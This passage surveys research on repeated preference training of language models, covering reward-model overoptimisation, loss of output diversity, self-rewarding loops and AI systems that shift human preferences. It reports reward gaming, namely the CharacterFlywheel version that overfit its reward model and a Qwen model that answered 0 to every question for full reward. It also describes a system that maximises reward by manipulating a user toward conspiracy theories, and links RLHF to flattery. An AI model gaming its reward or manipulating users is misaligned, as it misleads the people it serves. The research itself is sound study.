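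*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which the developer and the public each choose which of a model's outputs go into the next model's training data. As with α = 1, nothing ties later models to the first one. The paper proves that when the developer and the public have the same favourites, all other content disappears exponentially fast. When their favourites differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously keep both sides' favourites, give the two sides equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting model.

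### How sampling affects a single round

The choice of answers to compare can change the result even in a single round of training. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed source of answers makes IPO always favour an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. A source chosen to suit the particular preferences can make IPO favour that answer, for instance by supplying good answers more often. In some cases where majority preferences rank the answers consistently, changing the source can move the best answer to any position in IPO's ranking except last.

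Such reversals cannot happen when preferences are strongly transitive. Under a further condition on the preferences, however, a source that already favours the top answers widens the gaps between them. On-policy sampling from a good model can therefore make the next model less varied. DPO gives the same result for every source only if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

### Simulations with HelpSteer scores

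To see how common these effects are outside hand-made examples, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public Nvidia dataset in which people score answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four answers each. For every pair of answers, they picked one of the five attributes at random and turned the difference in scores on that attribute into a preference rate. They kept the resulting 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones and left out the rest.

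They then applied the update formula 3,000 times to each case. In the cyclic cases, the average size of the oscillations grew with α and with βλ. In the strongly transitive cases, raising either one pushed the final policy towards a single answer. Similar simulations of DPO also produced oscillation and concentration, but α affected the size of the oscillations much less.

These simulations didn't train a language model. Each policy was a list of four probabilities, and the formula replaced the optimisation. The cycles came partly from the random choice of attribute, since one pair might be compared on correctness and the next on verbosity, so the 118 cases don't show how often people's overall preferences form cycles. In two cases, the researchers also estimated each preference rate from only five simulated comparisons. The same kinds of behaviour appeared, but the timing and size of the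 changes varied a lot between repetitions.

### Four rounds of RLHF

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained real but small models through four full rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers.

In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the simulated labeller picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and optimised the policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 10,000), so it did little to prevent overoptimisation. They compared three choices that a developer has to make, and ran almost every combination eight times with different random seeds.

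| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to use | Latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Which reward model to use | Latest, average of all scores, lowest score, or average of the models' parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where to start the policy | Original model, latest policy, or a blend | Original model was most reliable |

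After the first round, the labeller's score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that distance, whichever labels the researchers used. Pooling all the labels gave the highest scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

Much of the benefit of pooling may come from having more labels. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times the size of the latest batch. A sample from all rounds, no larger than one batch, did only slightly better than the latest batch alone. Gao and colleagues had found that their reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so 1,000 labels may have been too few for a reliable reward model here too.

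Combining reward models was more useful with larger models. At 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest worked nearly as well as pooling the labels. Both methods reduce retraining but need more computation during optimisation, because they run every past reward model.

For most methods, improvement slowed after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, whichever options the researchers chose. The reward model's average score moved closer to the labeller's from round to round, but the distributions of the two scores still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point.

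### Recovering from a bad round

A badly overoptimised policy was hard to repair. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score from the labeller stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers had become less varied, which gave the algorithm fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting each round from a blend of the latest policy and the one it had started from led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

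Restarting from the original model avoids this problem because it removes the flaws the policy learned in earlier rounds, while the reward model keeps what it learned. Restarting also removes any useful progress the policy made, which limits how far it can improve. Wolf and colleagues suggest that blending could catch up with restarting over more rounds or with better reward models, but they did not train long enough to find out.

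Continuing from the latest policy resembles setting α = 1 in Chen and colleagues' formula, and restarting resembles setting α = 0. The comparison is rough because Wolf and colleagues also trained a new reward model in each round, but it agrees with the theory that a fixed anchor makes repeated training more stable.

Wolf and colleagues explain why no existing theorem guarantees that their process converges. A reward model is stable if retraining it on answers from the policy trained with it produces the same reward model. An earlier theorem shows that repeated retraining reaches a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in those answers. PPO can break this condition, since a small change in reward can lead to a very different policy.

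The main limitation is that the simulated labeller never changed and its labels were correct by definition. It labelled unfamiliar answers as reliably as familiar ones, so each new batch of labels corrected the reward model's latest errors. Real evaluators might miss those errors, and pooling their labels would not remove a bias they share.

### How fresh the answers need to be

Chen and colleagues' formula assumes unlimited labels, so it leaves out a large benefit of on-policy sampling, which is better coverage when labels are limited.

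Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this benefit in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy that wrote the answers. A fixed reward model labelled the chat answers, and a program checked the mathematics. The table gives scores in per cent, with GPT-4 judging the two chat benchmarks. A dash marks a setting they did not report.

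| Answer-writing model updated | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Never | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| Every 100 steps | – | – | 58.9 |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | – |
| Every step | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |

Updating the model occasionally worked about as well as updating it at every step, and both did much better than never updating it. The size of the gain on chat is less certain, because with GPT-4o as a second judge, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 38.3% without updates and 60.1% with an update at every step.

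A model's own answers, known as on-policy data, are not always the best data for training it. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) found that varied answers help most early in training and high-quality answers help most later, even when another model wrote them. In the later stage, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, gained 8.6 points from high-quality answers by another model and 3.0 from a more varied set. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that overusing on-policy data can destabilise training, and adds that researchers still don't know when such data helps.

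### Fifteen versions of a deployed chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the most detailed recent account of many rounds of training with human evaluators. It describes 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. Meta then ran a week-long test of each of the last eight versions on randomly chosen users.

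Seven of the eight versions increased both the number of users who engaged with the characters and how much they engaged. The exception was Version 12, which reduced engagement among active users by 2.9%. The reward model based on user conversations had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. But a second reward model, based on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

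Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted its reward model. They capped the reward model's preference for a new version at 65%, with 60% as the ideal. They also changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data to reduce the emoji. The next three versions did better.

The reward models went out of date quickly. The next table shows how accurately successive reward models predicted annotators' choices in a batch from December 2024. Annotators made some of these choices while reading an existing conversation and others while chatting with the character themselves.

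| Latest labels in training | Existing conversations | Annotators' own chats |
|---|---|---|
| September | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| October | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| November | 61.9% | 54.6% |
| December | 74.2% | 66.9% |

A reward model that was only three months old did little better than guessing on the annotators' own chats. The change in the chatbot's replies is one possible cause, but new features, different conversations and small changes to the guidelines may also have contributed. Training on the newer labels did not make the reward models worse on older batches, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that it helps to keep all the labels.

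Fresh prompts also helped. Starting from the same model, the team ran reinforcement learning on conversations with either the latest version or older versions. Training on the newer conversations raised engagement among active users by 10.6% more.

Nie and colleagues call their process "fundamentally stable and convergent". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a team can keep improving its chosen measure if it monitors each version and steps in when something goes wrong, not that the training loop settles by itself. Their measure was engagement, and people may spend more time with a character that flatters them. By version 7, the model's score on a test of difficult mathematics had fallen to 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model.

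### Where real models lose variety

Repeated preference training is only one reason chatbots give similar answers each time. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The Think version reasons before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. The table gives changes in percentage points of the original model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

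| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

In both models, most of the loss of variety came from imitating examples, before any preference training. The Think model's examples came from only two other models. The Instruct model started from the Think model as it stood after imitation, and regained some variety by training on examples from more sources. Each model went through DPO only once, so these results don't test the collapse that Chen and colleagues predict over many rounds. They show that a developer who sees variety falling should also check the example answers.

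Losing variety does no harm when the lost answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to separate this harmless loss from a loss of variety among correct answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, compared with 38% on a set of programming problems.

Developers can also select training data directly for variety. *DIVE* (2025) did this for models that improve by training repeatedly on their own solutions to mathematics problems. It increased measures of diversity by 10–45% without lowering solution quality. Selecting for variety is easier in mathematics, where a program can confirm that two different solutions are both correct, than on questions where someone has to decide which differences are worth keeping.

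## When the evaluator changes with the model

In the loops described so far, the evaluator's preferences stay the same. When a model judges its own answers, every update also changes the judge. People's standards may also shift as they use a model. Training can then stabilise because the model's answers and the evaluator's judgements have come to match, even if both are wrong.

### Models that grade their own answers

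In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of scoring an answer, keeping only scores that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and scored them out of five against written criteria. They used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest, then repeated the process with the new model as both writer and judge.

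| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Answer length, relative to the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| One round of self-judging | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new examples of judging. But most of its skill came from people, since the scoring examples had already raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The win rates are harder to interpret because GPT-4 chose the winners and the answers more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and saw the same trend. The model hardly improved at mathematics and logical reasoning, and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%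 over the two rounds.

They stopped there and called the results preliminary. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes an extension called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grading. Its developers reasoned that a judge becomes easy to exploit once it stops improving.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of training loops in which a model judges its own answers. It uses a simplified judge, where the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it, so the answers the model is most likely to give receive the highest reward.

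The paper does not work out what this does to individual answers, but the calculation is short. Putting the reward into the exact solution for KL-penalised training, with the current model as the reference policy, gives

new policy ∝ current policy × exp(β × log(current policy)) = current policy^(1 + β)

Each round raises every probability to the power 1 + β and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The table starts from invented probabilities and uses β = 0.5.

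| Round | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 58.2% | 27.1% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 81.7% | 14.6% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

After five rounds the model gives the first answer 98% of the time, whether that answer is "Cyril Ramaphosa" or "Jacob Zuma". The process also speeds up, because the log-odds between two answers grow by a constant factor each round, so a 51–49 lead becomes 91–9 after ten rounds. With a fixed evaluator and a reference policy that follows the latest model, the log-odds would grow by a constant amount instead.

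No round of training can change which answer is most common, which limits how much the model can gain. Suppose its most common answer is right on 60% of questions, but a single sampled answer is right only 45% of the time. Repeated rounds can raise accuracy from 45% to 60% and no further. A developer could get the same improvement without training by asking the model each question many times and taking the most common answer.

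Fu and colleagues' theorems concern how quickly a hesitant model becomes decisive. They measure hesitancy by the condition number κ, the average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's favourite answer). This can be enormous for long answers. A model that gives each of 100 words a probability of 90% gives the whole answer a probability of 0.9^100, so κ is about 38,000. In the worst case, after one round of training on n pairs of answers, the share of prompts on which the model still gives its favourite answer no more than half the probability is at least of order

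√(κ × log(number of candidate policies) / n)

If κ is about as large as n, one round can't reliably make the model decisive.

Over repeated rounds, the paper's upper limit on this kind of failure has two parts, one that remains and one that depends on the starting model through κ and shrinks exponentially. Each round divides the shrinking part by √(1 + √(nc)), where c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, the divisor is about 3.3. Because c also covers the starting model, κ cannot exceed 1/c. The shrinking part therefore starts no larger than the part that remains, so repetition can at most halve the limit.

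The first model becomes less hesitant but keeps the same favourite answer. Fu and colleagues describe the result as internal consistency, and their theorem would also hold for a model that became certain of a falsehood. The theorem also requires a clear gap between the favourite answer and the runner-up in every round. Yuan and colleagues' judge was less circular because it applied written criteria and could score a rare answer above a common one.

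### Where self-judging stalls or collapses

In mathematics and science, developers often use the model's own majority vote as the training signal. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model answers each question several times and every answer that matches the most common one receives a reward of 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most probable answer towards one, whether or not that answer is correct.

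Voting works for a while, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found the same pattern with every self-generated reward it tested. Accuracy first rose about as much as it did with training on correct answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. The early gains came from questions where the model's confidence matched its correctness. Training on a question the model got wrong reinforced that error, but could still help the model correct its answer to a different question.

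*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives the best evidence about the cause. When the researchers left out questions on which the majority was wrong, performance stayed stable. Without this filter, the majority became less and less accurate until performance collapsed. The filter is not a practical fix, because a developer who could identify every wrong majority would not need the vote.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to answer 0 to science questions regardless of their content. On one chemistry problem, it correctly calculated a mass of 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It still earned the full reward because all its attempts gave the same answer.

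The three-answer calculation can't explain this, because in it each question keeps its own original favourite. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to links between questions: an update that makes an answer more likely on one question also makes it more likely on others. Larger training sets and less certain starting models made collapse worse, while models that started out confident never collapsed, even in much longer training. That result is hard to reconcile with the rise and fall that the earlier study found everywhere. Developers also can't yet use the theory to identify safe runs, since its predictions were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) treats the question of when such training works as unsettled.

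A wrong majority does more damage the larger it is. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to a question agree on the same error, 20% are right and 10% are wrong in other ways. Majority voting rewards the 70% but not the 20%, so 90% of the answers get the wrong reward. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, compared this with rewarding each answer in proportion to how common it is, which lowers the average error in the reward from 0.90 to 0.66 in this example. They also trained a small model on arithmetic with controlled errors in the reward, and found that for the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones.

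Their remedy pools the answers of several models, so that no model's confidence determines its own reward. It scored 6.2% higher than the best self-rewarding method tested and came within 3.6% of training with verified answers. Pooling helps only where the models make different mistakes, and Zhou's panel of judges, described earlier, mostly made the same ones. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tried another way to make the reward depend less on the model being trained, using labels from a reference model that also changed during training. These labels became steadily more accurate, while the accuracy of ordinary majority labels fell to zero. When the reference model was kept fixed, label accuracy stayed at around 25%.

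Self-training can also strengthen a model's tastes and opinions. According to a survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), self-rewarding loops amplify a model's preference for its own outputs, and one study found that political bias grew over repeated rounds even when the researchers prevented a general collapse. But in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), models that learned by imitating earlier models' outputs seldom exaggerated a trait, and when one did, changing the random seed usually removed the effect. According to the same paper, a trait can grow easily if a company keeps updating a model on feedback from users who reward it.

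### When people's choices become training data

Users can influence later models without labelling anything. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from what people chose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when this process repeats.

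In one model of repeated training, a person sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^reward, which for two outputs is the Bradley–Terry model. The next AI model is then trained to imitate the chosen outputs. If K is very large, each round multiplies every output's probability by e^reward and rescales. After t rounds, the result matches a single round of RLHF with β = t, although nobody has trained a reward model or recorded a rejected output.

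The process is slower when people choose from fewer pictures. Suppose a model produces two kinds of picture equally often and people prefer the first kind 55% of the time. If they choose between two random pictures, both are the same kind in half the pairs, so the first kind's share rises to only 52.5% in the next model. If they choose from a very large set, it rises to 55%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^reward rises every round by an amount at least proportional to the variance of e^reward, until the average reaches its maximum and the variance disappears. If the first model gave the best outputs some probability, the final model produces only those outputs, in their original proportions. The proof assumes fixed preferences, an upper limit on rewards, unlimited data and a model flexible enough to imitate any distribution.

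An experiment with a small image generator illustrated this, using a classifier in place of people. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. When the reward was its confidence in any category, with no category deliberately favoured, their shares of the output still became steadily more unequal because the classifier's confidence was higher for some categories than for others.

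Adding real data each round limits the drift. If each round uses λ curated examples for every real one, and λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With four pictures to choose from (K = 4) and one curated example for every four real ones, the limit is log 4, or about 1.4 nats. The average of e^reward still ends up higher than in the real data. Real data is a weaker defence against sabotage. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data didn't undo the damage after attackers manipulated some of the choices.

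In the loop that Falahati and colleagues studied, described in the previous section, the developer chooses first and the public then chooses from the new model's outputs. If both have the same favourites, the model eventually produces only the outputs that tie for first place, or a single output if there is no tie. If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. If their favourites don't overlap, the developer's survive and the public's preferences select among them.

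These results assume that curated outputs eventually swamp the original data, that both sides' preferences stay fixed, and that each model reproduces its training data perfectly. The developer's advantage also depends on how the two choices combine. If both sides chose from very large sets and every round applied both choices in full, their rewards would add up. The order of the choices would then make no difference, and the outputs with the highest total would survive, which might be a compromise that neither side liked best.

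### Which version of a person should count?

If using a system changes what people want, even perfect knowledge of their preferences doesn't settle what the system should do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. For an assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than helping her eat better, and she might end up truly satisfied.

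In one formal model, a person has a different reward function in each state of mind, and the AI's actions can change that state. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores 100. A system that maximises total reward, with each exposure scored by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No policy is best for both the original and the converted Bob, because the original would never want to see this material, even if he came to believe it, while the converted Bob would always want to see it.

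Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers to whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so persuasion has no cost |
| The person at the start | Early views become locked in |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The system can't help people to improve their views beyond that |
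| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| The person now, ignoring later effects | Clickbait scores well |
| One version, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become | Doing nothing is often the only option |

Using the person's initial judgement can still give a system reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Updating the reward model regularly may not help, because someone whose views the system has already shaped may sincerely ask it to continue.

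A system that plans over a shorter period can't use slow persuasion and has less time to benefit from any persuasion. But it doesn't account for delayed harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes, so no planning period is safe in every case.

Ordinary RLHF most resembles the second row of the table, because evaluators judge an answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is one way to understand flattery and deception in language models. The resemblance is weaker for a single short answer, which has little time to change anyone's values, than for months of conversation with the same chatbot.

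We can't distinguish education from manipulation by the reward functions alone. Bob's case is arguably easy to judge because conspiracy theories are false, but that reasoning only works for matters of fact. If the system had instead introduced Bob to difficult music that he first disliked and then loved, the numbers could be identical and many people would approve.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The system may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The proposal would allow a tutor whose lessons every version of a student welcomes. In Bob's case it doesn't let the system act at all, and the researchers suggest that such a result may be a reason to ask whether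 anyone should build the system.

### Do people's standards shift?

There is some evidence that AI changes what people think and write. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the subject they wrote about. It also cites findings that help from AI alters the tone and meaning of people's writing and makes different people's work more alike. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, talking to a chatbot that took their side made people more certain that they were in the right. But to show that a full loop exists, researchers would need to follow the same people's preference labels over months of use and check whether the changes feed into later models.

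Wei and colleagues modelled such a loop mathematically. People choose among a model's outputs, the next model learns from their choices, and their preferences then move part of the way towards that model's average output. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, where preferences are fixed, the model comes to produce only the outputs people like most. When preferences move, the model can end up producing only one output, and this can be any distinct output that it already produces often enough and that people's preferences start close enough to. People's preferences then shift to match that output.

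Mixing in enough fixed reference data gives the loop a single end state, whatever its starting point. But even if people never prefer one output to another more than 88% of the time, the proof applies only if reference data makes up over 99.7% of each training set. With the stronger preferences in the experiments, curated data would have to make up less than one part in ten billion of each set.

In practice, far less reference data was enough. Wei and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator, using a formula to simulate its users' preferences. Without reference data, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats led to mostly cats. When real images made up 90% of each training set, all ten categories stayed close to their original shares with either initial preference. But the simulated preferences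 moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so these runs mainly show the effect of the initial preference. In further tests, preferences that drifted faster or slower still led to lock-in.

They also looked for the cheapest reference data that would keep each of four costly categories above 8% of the output. Their mixture met this target when real images made up a third of each training set. An even mixture of all categories also met it when it made up 80% of the training set, but it cost about 1.5 times as much. At 50% of the training set, the even mixture cost slightly less than theirs, but all four categories fell below the target.

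Reference data can keep a loop stable, but it doesn't resolve Carroll and colleagues' question. Someone has to decide which categories to protect and at what level, and a fixed dataset ties later models to the standards of the people who assembled it. If the public changes its mind for good reasons, the same data will keep the model from changing too.
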